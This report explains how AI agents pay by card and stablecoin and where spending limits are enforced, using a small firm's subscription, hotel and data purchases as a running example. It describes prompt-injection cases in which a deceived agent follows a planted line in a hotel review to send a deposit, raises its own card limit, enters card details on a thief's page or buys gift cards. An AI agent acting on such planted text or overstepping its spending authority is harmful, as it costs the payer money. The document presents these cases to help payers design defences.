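# Payment methods for AI agents and the spending controls they provide

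## How an agent pays and who can refuse the payment

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as reading web pages, filling in forms, running code and calling other software. Some agents now also buy things on behalf of a person or firm, the payer, who gives them a card number, access to a digital currency account or another means of payment. The control surface is all the settings and checks that let the payer limit, approve, watch or stop those payments, including monthly card caps and approval requests on a phone.

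*AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026) describes the usual online payment, in which a person enters card details, signs in and clicks approve. That click is also a safeguard, because the person sees the price and the name of the shop before any money moves. An agent that pays unattended removes this safeguard, and the payer has to replace it. *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that agents may need only permission to spend, not money of their own. A company would keep its funds in one place, and a control layer would decide which agent may pay whom, how much and for what purpose.

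A small firm will serve as the example throughout. Its agent has three jobs:

- renew one named software subscription at $120 a month
- book a hotel for up to $400
- buy data from an online service at $0.01 a request, within $20 a month, which allows 2,000 requests

The data price is realistic. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* mentions Firecrawl, which sells web scraping (automatically copying web pages) for $0.01 a query.

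The subscription and the hotel are ordinary online purchases, except that an agent makes them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* calls this macro commerce and finds cards well suited to it. The data purchase is micro commerce, in which one piece of software pays another, usually well under a dollar. Cards suit these payments poorly because part of the card fee is fixed. A 30-cent fee would be thirty times the price of one request. Firecrawl accepts cards, but customers who pay per query in digital currency don't need a subscription. The firm therefore uses a card for the first two purchases and a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, for the third.

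### A card payment

To pay for the hotel, the agent enters the card number on the booking page. Four parties then handle the payment: the merchant (here, the hotel), its processor, the card network and the issuer. The processor, a company that handles card messages for merchants, turns the booking into a payment request and sends it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network routes the request to the issuer, the bank or card company that gave the payer the card and runs the account behind it. The request includes the amount, the merchant's name and location, and a merchant category code, which card networks assign by line of business. It usually includes nothing about what was bought, so the issuer can see that a hotel in a certain city is requesting $380, but not which room or nights the payment covers.

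The issuer checks that the card is active and the account can cover the $380, looks for signs of fraud, and applies any limit the payer has set on the card. It then approves or declines the payment, normally within a few seconds, and this decision is called the authorization. If it approves, the issuer reserves the $380, but no money has moved yet.

Money moves after the merchant captures the payment, which means claiming the final amount after authorization. A software seller usually does this immediately, but a hotel may wait until the guest leaves, and the amount can change in the meantime. For example, a hotel can get authorization for $380 and then capture $412 after adding breakfast and a city tax. A $400 cap that the issuer applies only at authorization would not prevent this.

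Any of the four parties can stop a card payment. The merchant can turn down the order, and the processor or the network can block what looks like fraud. The issuer ordinarily applies the payer's own limits, so it is the enforcement point (a party or program that can refuse a payment) that matters most to the payer. If the software seller keeps the card on file for the subscription, it can submit each month's charge without the agent, and no instruction to the agent will prevent a rise from $120 to $180. The issuer still receives an authorization request every month and can refuse it.

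### A stablecoin payment

Agents that pay in stablecoins usually use USDC, which tracks the dollar. USDC is recorded on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in sync. Each account has an address and a matching private key, which is a long secret number. Software that has the key can produce a signature, which is data that anyone can check against the address but nobody can feasibly forge without the key.

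To pay for one data request, the wallet, the software that holds the key, signs a message to move 0.01 USDC from the firm's address to the seller's. The wallet or another party then submits the signed message to the blockchain. The token contract, the program that records every holder's USDC balance, checks that the signature matches the firm's address and that the firm's balance covers the amount. If both checks pass, it lowers the firm's balance and raises the seller's. The payment settles when the blockchain records the change, often within seconds. A plain transfer like this has no separate authorization and capture, so the signed amount is the amount that moves. The payer also has no bank to ask for the money back.

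The token contract applies the same checks to a $500 transfer to a thief as to a $0.01 transfer to the data seller. Circle, the company behind USDC, can block an address, but it does not enforce a payer's budget. A company outside the payer's own systems reviews every card payment and can decline it, whereas whoever holds the key to a plain stablecoin account decides which payments to make.

The most widely used way for software to make such payments is x402, an open protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the client retries with a signed payment. A service called a facilitator checks the payment for the merchant, submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain data firm TRM Labs, points out that nobody reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's broadcast, so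 the protocol has no place for a confirmation step or a hold. The analysis is right about the protocol but overstates the payer's difficulty, because the payer can add a check before the signature by keeping the key in a service that refuses large amounts or asks a person first.

### Where a limit holds against a deceived agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text that makes the agent act for someone other than the payer. For example, a hotel review might include a line telling guests to first send a $390 deposit to a certain address, and the agent may treat this as a step in the booking. Training makes models better at ignoring planted text but not immune to it, so the payer needs limits that hold even when the agent is fooled.

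How well a limit holds depends on where it sits. From weakest to strongest against a deceived agent, the places are these:

1. The agent's instructions. The firm can write "never spend more than $400 on a hotel" into the text that the agent works from. Strictly this is no enforcement point at all, since an instruction cannot refuse a payment. The firm's rule and the planted line both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either.
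2. The program that runs the agent. Ordinary code receives the agent's request to pay, compares the amount with a limit and drops the request if it is too high. Clever wording has no effect on a comparison of two numbers. The danger is a way round. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the file that contains the limit, or find the card number and type it into a web page itself.
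3. The wallet or signing service. If the key sits on a separate system, the agent can only propose a payment, which the service signs or refuses. A deceived agent can ask for the $390 transfer but cannot produce the signature. It can still get anything that the service's rules allow.
4. The card issuer, or a contract on the blockchain. Every authorization request on the card goes to the issuer, whoever presents the number, so the issuer's limit also covers a thief who copied the card details and never touched the firm's software. A smart account, a blockchain account that contract code runs, can do similar work for stablecoins by rejecting any transfer that breaks its spending rules.

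This ranking is about deception, and a different concern could change the order. The issuer is hard to bypass but has little information about the task. It would approve a $380 room in the wrong city because it doesn't know the trip's destination. A program running alongside the agent can compare the booking with the trip's dates and destination, so it is worth keeping a check there even when the issuer has a firm cap.

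The ranking also fails if the agent can change the limit. Suppose the firm gives its agent a login to the card provider so that it can create a new card for each purchase, and the same login can raise a card's limit. A deceived agent could raise the limit from $400 to $4,000 and then pay, and the issuer would approve the payment because it is within the new limit. Whichever company enforces it, a limit controls the agent only if changing it requires a credential that the agent does not have and cannot get, such as a separate administrator's login.

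The payer's exposure is the most it can lose through one payment method before someone stops it. If the data wallet holds $500 and the $20 budget exists only in the agent's instructions, the exposure is $500. If the firm tops the wallet up to $20 each month from an account the agent cannot reach, the agent can lose at most $20 before the next top-up, because the token contract will not transfer more than the balance. This goes against the PYMNTS advice that the wallet hold no money of its own, but the small balance limits spending as a permission would.

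A cap on each payment would not help much with the data job. A fault that made the agent repeat its request would produce thousands of $0.01 payments, each correct in amount and recipient. Colson, in *The New World of Machine-to-Machine Payments*, an article for the Atlanta Fed, calls for safeguards against such runaway micro-charges. Hodge notes that payments like these fall below nearly every threshold on value and above nearly every threshold on count. To stop them, some enforcement point has to keep a running total of all payments.

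### When these methods arrived and how much agents use them

x402 launched in May 2025. The same year Mastercard introduced Agent Pay, its programme for card payments by agents, and Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders by the holiday season. In September 2025 Google announced AP2, a protocol for signed records, or mandates, of what an agent may buy. The payments company Stripe and the blockchain project Tempo followed in mid-March 2026 with the Machine Payments Protocol, and in June Mastercard (2026) added Agent Pay for Machines, for frequent payments of very small amounts. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details, at first for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

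Few people use any of this yet. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agentic commerce "remains very small" compared with the rest of the business. In July 2026 Mastercard cited an estimate that agents mediate 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent purchase about half the size of the average e-commerce purchase.

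The counts of stablecoin payments are much larger and deserve more suspicion. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402. The sums involved are tiny. Visa, after excluding tests and identified wash trades (payments that people in effect make to themselves), counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million in total up to 21 April 2026. That averages about 14 cents each, although Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent. a16z crypto, an investor with an interest in high numbers, compares a press report of $24 million in agent payments over 30 days with another firm's data showing roughly $3 million for the same period.

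Hodge went furthest in trying to identify who was paying. Known facilitators had settled 198.9 million x402 payments, worth about $52.7 million, on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Agents appeared to account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months. For 2026, Hodge estimates agents' spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is consistent with the low end of that range.

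Even these figures depend on a guess about how agents behave, since a scheduled script and an agent leave the same record on a blockchain. Hodge assumed that an agent's payments vary in amount, and concedes that this may miss single-purpose agents. The example firm's agent, which repeatedly pays one seller $0.01, would count as a script even under the looser test.

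## Choosing the limits and the payment method

Suppose the firm's manager asks the agent to "book a decent room near the conference in Lisbon for 9 and 10 March, up to $400". A card issuer or wallet service can compare amounts, dates and identifiers but cannot act on the request as worded, so the firm has to restate it in those terms before choosing a payment method.

### Turning an instruction into limits

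Eight kinds of limit cover nearly everything that payment systems can check: the payee, the amount of each payment, the total, the period after which a cap renews, the expiry date, the merchant's category, the number of uses, and the approval threshold, at which a payment must wait for a person. Few systems offer all eight. *Payment Mandate*, in the documentation for Google's AP2 protocol, defines fields for all but the merchant category and the approval threshold. Coinbase's *Spend permissions*, which apply to smart accounts, specify the spender, the token, an allowance for each period, and a start and end.

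For the three jobs, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Subscription | Hotel | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | the named software seller | three hotels the manager picked | the data seller's blockchain address |
| Amount per payment | $120 | $400 | $0.01 |
| Total | $1,440 | $400 | $240 |
| Period | $120 a month | none | $20 a month |
| Expiry | after 12 months | check-out day | after 12 months |
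| Category | software | hotels | none |
| Number of uses | 12 | 1 | 2,000 a month |
| Approval threshold | any other seller or price | every booking | once the month's $20 is gone |
| Not checkable | the right plan and number of seats | comfort, noise, the purpose of the trip | whether the data is accurate or useful |

The item, its quality and the purpose of the purchase can rarely be checked, because payment data usually leaves them out. A signed mandate can include more, such as the cart, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the signatures do not show that the cart matched the person's request. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' purchases, gives the example of a payment under a Mastercard credential that names the approved merchants and sets a $60 ceiling. The payment meets both limits. A further check on whether the agent bought the right thing also passes when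 it should fail, because it relies on the agent's own report.

Spending controls have no field for "decent", but the manager can pick three decent hotels and limit the payee list to them. Where no such substitute exists, a person should review the payment before it goes through. This is a better guide to setting the approval threshold than the amount alone. The hotel booking needs review even at $250, since a cheap room in the wrong district is still a waste. The data job doesn't need approval for each request, since anyone who received 2,000 prompts a month would soon approve them unread. FluxA, a service that handles x402 payments for agents, lets the agent pay unattended until it reaches the monthly limit, then requires a one-time approval for the next payment.

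A purchase at a lower price can also need approval. For example, the agent might find a reseller that offers the same subscription for $95. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) treats this purchase as outside the agent's authority even though it is within the spending limit, because the company approved a renewal with a different supplier. The firm may have reasons to keep its supplier that the agent doesn't know about, such as files stored in its existing account. A cap on the amount would allow the $95 payment, and so would a limit to software sellers. A payee limit would stop it, but not every card has one. Stripe, a payments company that also lets firms issue cards, still has limits by merchant ID in private preview, according to its *Issuing spending controls*. Without a payee limit, the program that runs the agent has to detect the change of supplier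 and ask for approval. If the firm would welcome the saving, it can approve the reseller in advance.

Many finance departments already use such checks. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments.

Software can also drop a limit that the payer intended. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes a camera purchase in which the merchant's quotation tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 but no payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the mandate and sets no payee limit because it received no payee. The user, who expected to pay $50, approves the mandate relying on the merchant's explanation, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

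In that case an empty field meant no restriction, and this is common. On FluxA, even a limit of 0 turns the cap off. On a Stripe card, a $400 limit for hotels restricts only hotel spending. The card still works at other merchants unless the firm also sets the allowed categories, and Stripe's default limit of $500 a day no longer applies, because it covers only cards with no spending limits at all. Other providers' defaults may be too high for a small job. Circle's default limit for an agent's wallet is 100 USDC a month, five times the firm's data budget.

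A limit can also fail because software confuses cents with dollars. AP2 defines the top of an amount range as a whole number of cents, so $400 is 40000, yet the example beside that definition gives 100.50, and the example of a total budget gives 1000.00. Software that reads 40000 as dollars raises the hotel limit a hundredfold. In *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), all 120 payments generated with this confusion could move money outside what the buyer had approved. A test payment just above each limit will reveal the error before the agent starts spending.

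### Working out the exposure

The exposure of a payment method follows from its limits:

**exposure = the smallest of (funded balance, lifetime cap, period cap × periods touched) + late charges**

The smallest figure counts because a payment has to satisfy every limit. A limit counts as infinite if it doesn't exist or if a deceived agent can change it. The funded balance includes any credit line and any automatic top-up that arrives before someone intervenes. The formula omits the cap on each payment because an agent can pay many times. If the number of payments is fixed, however, multiplying it by that cap gives a lifetime cap, which never renews. For example, a single payment capped at $400 has a lifetime cap of $400.

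You et al. derive the third term for wallet permissions by multiplying the period cap by the number of periods that overlap the time the permission is valid. If the permission has no expiry, the result is unbounded. Their tests included 30 permissions with renewing allowances that could add up to more than the buyer's cap. A simulation of the intended payment passed all 30, because that payment was within the cap and the excess would come from later payments.

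Spending can touch more limit periods than a payer expects. Stripe's default limit for a new card is $500 a day, and the day starts at midnight UTC. An agent that spends $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01 has spent $1,000 in two minutes without breaking the limit. Midnight UTC is 7 p.m. in New York in winter, so for a firm there both payments fall on the same evening.

The same effect occurs over longer windows. Suppose a card has a limit of $25 a week and nobody looks at it for 30 days. Weekly limits on the card platform Ramp reset as Sunday begins, according to Ramp's *Can spend program limits reset on a daily, weekly, or monthly cycle?*. If the 30 days start on a Saturday, they cover that Saturday, four full weeks and one more Sunday. They therefore touch six calendar weeks, and the exposure is 6 × $25 = $150. A payer who thinks of $25 a week as $100 a month underestimates the exposure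 by a third. Monthly limits have the same problem, but less often. The 30 days from 31 January to 1 March 2027 touch three calendar months, so a $20 monthly limit would allow $60.

A rolling limit avoids the sudden increase in available budget when a fixed limit resets. Kova's *SpendingLimitRule*, a rule for agents' wallets, uses a sliding window, adding up the spending in the period just before each payment. With a rolling daily limit, $500 spent at 23:59 still counts at 00:01. But a rolling limit of $500 a day allows about $15,000 a month. A lifetime cap limits total spending. Ramp offers one as a limit that "does not repeat", and the fund locks once the agent has spent the amount.

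The limit may not apply to late charges. Stripe warns that tips and fees can post later and push spending past it. Its running totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, so several payments in quick succession might exceed the limit before the total updates. Extras matter more in the hotel job. If $400 has to cover breakfast and city tax, the firm should set the authorization limit lower, perhaps at $370. A plain stablecoin transfer has no late charges.

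The data wallet's exposure stays at $20 only if a person refills it by hand. If it refills automatically each month and nobody checks it, the exposure grows by $20 a month until it reaches the $240 lifetime cap. The subscription card has a $120 monthly cap, and if someone checks it every 30 days, the exposure is usually two months' caps, or $240.

### A card or a stablecoin

The firm should use a card for the hotel and the subscription. Almost all hotels and software sellers accept cards, and many accept nothing else online except a bank transfer or a payment app. The issuer can refuse a charge even when the merchant has the card on file. The firm can also dispute the charge if the hotel turns out not to exist, which is a useful right for a $400 purchase. PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026) reports that Ryan Taylor of WEX, a payments company, thinks controls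 like those on virtual cards could solve one of the hardest problems with agents. WEX has an interest in that answer, but Taylor is right about these two purchases because the controls already exist and the merchants don't need to change anything.

Stablecoins make the most sense for tiny purchases from sellers the buyer hasn't used before. With x402, as Coinbase describes it, a buyer sees the price, pays and gets access, with no checkout page, card form or signup. An agent that needs one fact from each of twenty sellers can therefore pay them all without opening an account with each. A wallet can also allow tighter limits on payees than many cards do. Circle lets a wallet's owner restrict transfers to listed addresses, although the owner has to get the seller's correct address from a trusted source.

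Stablecoin Insider's *How to price an x402 API in USDC* notes that a settled USDC payment has no card-network chargeback, the procedure by which a card issuer takes money back from a merchant. This drawback hardly matters for a one-cent request, which is too small to be worth disputing, but it is a good reason to pay for a hotel by card.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) lets a buyer pay for a web request by card or over Lightning, a payment network for bitcoin, as well as in stablecoins, according to MPP's *Frequently asked questions*. Stripe's *Machine payments* gives a minimum of 0.01 USDC for a stablecoin payment and $0.50 for a card payment made through one of Stripe's payment tokens, which stand in for the card details. The firm's one-cent request just meets the stablecoin minimum but is far below the card minimum.

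### The fee on a one-cent purchase

Stripe's standard US fee for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, which Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* confirmed against Stripe's price list on 3 November 2026. The fee on a $0.01 request would be $0.30029, so collecting $20 for the month's 2,000 requests would cost $600.58 in fees. Stripe doesn't allow charges this small. Its *Supported currencies* explains that a minimum charge keeps the fee from exceeding the payment.

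For stablecoin payments, the fee goes to the facilitator. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* handles a seller's first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month for free, then charges $0.001 for each, a tenth of the price of one request. PayAI, another facilitator, charges the same after 10,000 free settlements. All of a seller's customers share its free transactions, so a busy seller will pay the full rate on the firm's requests. Coinbase says in its help pages that the blockchain's network fee is separate, which could add to the cost.

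Coinbase's batch settlement is much cheaper. The buyer makes a deposit and signs a voucher for each request. The facilitator checks the vouchers without using the blockchain, and the seller later claims thousands of them in one transaction. One deposit and one claim would cost $0.002 for the month.

The agent could also buy the $20 of data as prepaid credit in a single purchase. The card fee would be $0.88. The fee at a Stripe checkout that accepts stablecoins would be $0.30, based on the 1.5% rate in Stablecoin Insider's *How to accept x402 USDC payments on Stripe*.

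| How the firm pays for 2,000 requests | Fee | Share of the $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 card payments of $0.01, if Stripe allowed them | $600.58 | 3,003% |
| 40 card payments of $0.50 | $12.58 | 63% |
| 2,000 separate x402 payments, at the full rate | $2.00 | 10% |
| One card payment of $20 for credit | $0.88 | 4.4% |
| One stablecoin payment of $20 for credit | $0.30 | 1.5% |
| x402 with batch settlement | $0.002 | 0.01% |

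The seller pays these fees, and buyers notice them mainly as higher prices or minimum purchases.

A single card payment for $20 of credit costs less than half as much in fees as 2,000 separate stablecoin payments through x402. Its exposure is also $20, provided that the firm turns off automatic recharging. A card is therefore a good choice for the data job too if the agent will buy from only one seller and that seller offers prepaid credit.

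Prepaid credit works badly when an agent buys from many sellers. Twenty accounts with $20 of credit in each would tie up $400, most of it unused, and someone would have to open the accounts. Prepaid credit also doesn't help if the seller requires card customers to subscribe, as Firecrawl does. The example firm's data seller has the same requirement, so the firm pays for the data by stablecoin.

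## Giving an agent its own virtual card

The firm should use separate scoped cards for the hotel and the subscription. A scoped card is a virtual card number that the payer limits by amount, merchant, merchant category, period or number of uses. The firm can then set limits that fit each purchase and cancel one card without interrupting the other purchase. Giving virtual cards to agents was already common before anyone sold cards for the purpose. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) quotes Immad Akhund, chief executive of the business finance company Mercury, as saying that people had been "manually issuing our virtual cards to agents" before Mercury launched its agent cards in August 2026.

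Stripe's *Issuing for agents* documents the process from creating a card to checking the final charge. A firm must apply for access and needs someone who can write a small program.

### Setting up the card

The firm first creates a cardholder, the person or business that the card belongs to, and then a virtual card under that cardholder. A limit on the cardholder covers all its cards together, so a monthly limit of $490 ($120 for the subscription and $370 for the hotel) would still apply if a faulty program created ten hotel cards. Replacing a card doesn't give the agent a new budget, because Stripe counts spending on the old card against the new card's limits.

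The two cards might have these settings:

| Setting | Subscription card | Hotel card |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed category | the code on the seller's last charge | hotels, motels and resorts |
| Allowed country | the seller's | Portugal |
| Limit per authorization | $120 | $370 |
| Limit per month | $120 | $370 |
| Cancel after | 12 payments | 1 payment |
| Metadata | the approved seller | the approved hotel, the dates, a booking number |

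Once the firm lists an allowed category or country, Stripe blocks all others. The hotel settings therefore suit a direct booking better than one through an online travel agency, which may charge the card from another country and under a different category. In April 2026, Stripe also added a control based on whether the card is physically present, which is useful because an agent buys only online.

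Stripe takes amounts in cents, so the firm enters the $370 hotel limit as 37000. Stripe's guide for agents describes the spending periods as rolling, but its reference page describes resets at midnight UTC, and the firm should plan for those. Stripe also caps each authorization at $10,000, whatever the firm sets, but that cap is far too high to protect either job.

The firm makes the hotel card single-use by setting its payment count to 1. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, an approved authorization above $1 counts immediately, and Stripe then cancels the card. An authorization of $1 or less counts only if the merchant captures it, because many merchants use small authorizations to test a card. A single-use card allows one such test and declines a second, but the real charge can still go through afterwards.

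Single-use cards can fail on legitimate purchases. If the hotel charges a deposit and then the balance, the card will already be cancelled when the second charge arrives. The firm would need to allow two payments and set a lower limit on each, since two payments of $370 come to $740. A limit equal to the exact price can also be too low. Spendesk, another card provider, says some payments fail because a test authorization and the real charge together exceed the card's balance, and it recommends a slightly higher budget.

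For the subscription, a payment count of 12 cancels the card after the twelfth payment. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* explains that Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards, so with an expiry date alone, the seller could keep charging after that date.

The last step is to attach metadata, which is a set of labels the firm defines. Stripe stores these labels with the card and includes them in every authorization request. Stripe's sample card has a label called "allowed_merchant" that names one supplier. This label does not block other merchants by itself, so the firm's own program has to compare it with the merchant in the request and decline the payment if they differ.

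### The order of the checks

When a merchant requests money, Stripe first applies the fixed controls, checking that the balance behind the cards covers the amount, that the card is active and that the spending controls allow the charge. If any check fails, Stripe declines the payment without asking the firm. The firm's program can therefore add restrictions but cannot approve a payment that fails these checks.

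If the request passes, Stripe sends it to the firm's webhook, a web address where a program receives the request and replies with an approval or a refusal. If the firm hasn't set up a webhook for these decisions, Stripe approves whatever the fixed controls allow, so the hotel card works at any hotel in Portugal that charges $370 or less.

The program has 2 seconds to respond by default. After that, according to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, the firm's timeout settings determine whether Stripe approves or declines the charge. For an agent's card, the firm should set this to decline. An occasional renewal will fail while the server is down, but approving charges on timeout would suspend the merchant check for the whole outage. Stripe is also previewing Autopilot, which applies preset rules when the firm's program fails to give a valid response.

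The firm should monitor the reason Stripe records for each authorization as well as the result. An approved payment can have the reason "webhook_timeout" or "webhook_error", which means the firm's program didn't make the decision.

Two seconds is too short for a person to review a booking, so the manager has to approve it earlier. The manager approves a hotel and a price, and the program records both before it creates the card. When the hotel requests payment, ordinary code compares the request with the record. The hotel's name may look different on a card payment than on its website, so it is better to match the merchant ID from an earlier charge if the firm has one.

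Stripe also supplies a fraud score and the results of checks on the billing address and security code. It treats a low score with matching details as a reason to approve. Matching details are weak evidence that an agent's purchase is legitimate, because a deceived agent still has the correct address and code. The program should decline a payment if a result is bad, but if the results are good, it should still compare the payment with the manager's approval.

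In rare cases a payment bypasses both stages. If Stripe fails to respond to the card network, the network may approve or decline the payment itself. Stripe tells businesses to treat the network's approval as valid even if Stripe declined the payment, because the merchant may still capture the money.

### Locking a card to one merchant

A merchant lock would enforce the payee limit without relying on the firm's program. At the end of November, Stripe's guide for agents still described only category and amount controls, so a firm without access to the private preview of merchant-ID controls has to use its webhook to check the merchant.

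Checkout.com, a payments company that also issues cards, offers such controls. Its *Card controls* describes lists of merchant IDs that a card may or may not pay. If a firm combines several lists of allowed merchants or categories, the card works at any merchant covered by at least one of them. For example, if the firm allows all hotels and later adds one hotel's merchant ID, the card still works at every hotel. To limit the card to that one hotel, the firm should use the merchant-ID list alone.

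On Checkout.com, a spending limit that lists particular merchants applies to each of them separately, so a $370 limit that names the manager's three hotels would allow $1,110 in total. The firm can prevent this by adding a $370 limit on all spending, since the strictest limit applies.

It is less clear whether Mercury's agent cards can be locked to one merchant. Mercury's *Adding a merchant lock* describes a permanent lock for ordinary virtual cards, but it predates agent cards. CFOtech US reports that the budgets Mercury launched with agent cards can restrict merchants by name or category code. The only control in the set-up steps in Mercury's *Agent cards* is a daily, weekly or monthly spending limit. Before relying on a lock, the firm should try the card at a second merchant and confirm that the payment fails.

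Ramp creates a new card number for each purchase. The number works at only one merchant, is capped at the requested amount and expires after the first authorization or 12 hours, whichever comes first. Because the agent requests the number, a deceived agent could ask for one that works at the wrong merchant. The fund behind the card protects against deception because it is a budget with its own limit, merchant rules and approvals.

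Ramp's agent cards are a poor fit for both of the firm's purchases. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* rules out subscriptions and other charges to a stored card. It also rules out 3D Secure, an extra identity check that affects online payments in the European Economic Area, which includes Portugal. Ramp's marketing guide, *Virtual cards for AI agents*, names software subscriptions as a leading use for agent cards in general, but the restrictions are the better guide to what will work.

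### Who can raise the limit

Mercury has the clearest separation between paying with a card and controlling its limit. An agent can read an agent card's full number, but only a person using Mercury's app can create the card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and the customer cannot turn this rule off. Software can create Mercury's ordinary virtual cards and change their limits, but it cannot read their full numbers. A deceived agent therefore cannot raise a card's limit and then use the same card to pay.

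On Stripe, whoever holds a key with permission to update cards can change the cards' limits at any time. Only the firm's program needs that permission, not the paying agent. Stripe also suggests using agents to watch transactions, freeze suspicious cards and adjust limits. A separate agent with its own credentials should do that work, because otherwise a page that deceives the paying agent could also get it to change its own limit.

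Checkout.com lets customers edit or delete their own controls. It can also apply controls that customers may tighten but not loosen. If it sets a lifetime limit of €100, for example, a customer can set a limit of €80 but not €150. Customers should still keep the credentials for their own controls away from the agent, because replacing a spending limit resets the amount available.

Ramp's *Payments* says that a Ramp agent acts for the employee who connected it and uses that employee's permissions. Creating an agent card also requires the "spend_limits:write" permission. It would be prudent to connect the agent through an employee who cannot edit funds, and then to test whether the agent can edit them.

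Privacy.com, which issues virtual cards to consumers, takes the opposite approach to Mercury. According to Anthropic's listing *Privacy.com*, the service's connection to Claude lets an agent read a card number, unpause the card and raise its spending limit. An agent that can do all three has no firm spending limit, so the payer should disable the last two tools or require a person's approval for each use.

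| Issuer | Lock to one merchant | Who can raise a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | private preview, or the firm's own program | anyone with a key that can update cards |
| Mercury | available on ordinary virtual cards; test it on agent cards | only a person, in the app |
| Checkout.com | merchant-ID lists | the customer, within any limits Checkout.com has fixed |
| Ramp | one merchant per card number | depends on the connected employee's permissions |

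For this firm, Mercury is the easier choice for the subscription because the firm doesn't need its own program to use the limit. Stripe suits the hotel better because it can cancel the card after one payment. A Mercury card with a $370 monthly limit could be charged another $370 the next month unless someone froze or cancelled it.

### Totals that lag behind spending

The 30-second lag in Stripe's running totals matters most when payments come in quick succession. Suppose a card has a $1,000 monthly limit and a faulty agent makes twenty $100 purchases within 30 seconds. In the worst case, the recorded total is still zero when the last request arrives, so Stripe approves all twenty and the agent spends $2,000, which is $1,000 over the limit.

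This is an inference from the documented delay, and Stripe's documentation contains no report of such a case. A shorter delay would do less damage. With one purchase a second and a five-second delay, fourteen purchases would pass, totaling $1,400.

A small prepaid balance is the best protection against this. Stripe deducts each approved authorization from the balance behind the cards, and the 30-second warning applies to spending totals. If the balance updates immediately, funding it with $1,000 would stop the eleventh purchase. The example firm could keep $490 in the balance for the month, with no credit line or automatic top-ups.

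The firm's program can also keep its own total, but it has to record each approval before it considers the next request. If it checks twenty simultaneous requests against the same old total, it will repeat Stripe's mistake. For the hotel, a limit of one payment is simpler than either measure.

### Charges that grow after approval

Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that once a payment is approved, spending controls, the firm's real-time decisions and the card's status don't affect its capture, so the final charge can exceed the limit. Cancelling the card after booking doesn't stop the charge, and hotels have up to 31 days to capture it.

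Card networks permit some of this and call it overcapture. According to Checkout.com's *Overcapture a payment*, Visa lets hotels capture up to 15% more than the authorized amount, and merchants in some other categories up to 20%. Mastercard allows it only for restaurants in the United States that charge US cards. Airwallex, another card issuer, says in *Handle Overcaptures* that it has to honour these charges even if they exceed the card's limit, and that they can push the customer's balance below zero. A prepaid balance therefore cannot prevent all overspending.

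Visa's allowance excludes merchants in the European Economic Area, so a hotel in Lisbon should not be able to use it. A $370 authorization limit there leaves $30 for extras. At a New York hotel, the same limit on a Visa card would allow a final charge of up to $425.50. To keep that charge within $400, the firm would divide $400 by 1.15 and set the limit at $347.

Some hotels instead send an incremental authorization, a further request for approval to charge for extras such as room service. This is safer for the payer because the firm's program can refuse the extra amount without cancelling the original approval. Exchange rates can also change the final amount. If the Lisbon hotel charges in euros, the dollar amount is an estimate until the hotel captures the payment.

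The network ceilings don't stop every excessive charge. In Stripe's example, a merchant captures $92 after a $75 authorization. The increase is almost 23%, which is above every percentage ceiling in Checkout.com's list. The firm should set an alert for any difference between the authorized and captured amounts, so it can dispute an overcharge in time.

A merchant can also submit a force post, which is a capture without authorization. Stripe says network rules require it to process these charges, even on a cancelled single-use card. In its example, a $5 force post arrives after a $15 purchase has used up the card. Mercury warns that a force post may get past a merchant lock. No card setting prevents this, so the alert should also cover captures that have no matching authorization.

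### What a category code leaves open

A marketplace may sell printer paper, phones and gift cards under one merchant category code, so the issuer can't tell from the code which of them the agent is buying. If the firm allows that category so its agent can buy paper, a thief can trick the agent into buying gift cards and sending over their redemption codes. Even a hotel code can cover gift vouchers as well as rooms.

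According to Ramp's guide, category rules prevent agents from buying gift cards or shopping at consumer marketplaces. This works if the payer blocks the whole category, but the rules don't block some items and allow others at a shop the agent needs to use.

Category controls are still worth setting because they make a stolen card number harder to use. The firm should allow as few category codes as possible and take the subscription's code from an earlier charge instead of guessing it. It should then add a merchant lock or check the merchant in its own program. Neither distinguishes between products within a marketplace, so a person should approve each marketplace basket before the program creates a card for its total.

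### A card number the agent can read

To pay on an ordinary checkout page, an agent usually retrieves the card number, expiry date and security code and enters them in a form. The details may then remain in the model's context, in logs or with the company that provides the model. Mercury warns customers that once an agent retrieves card details, protecting them is up to the agent and the AI provider. A prompt injection could also lead the agent to enter the details on a thief's page.

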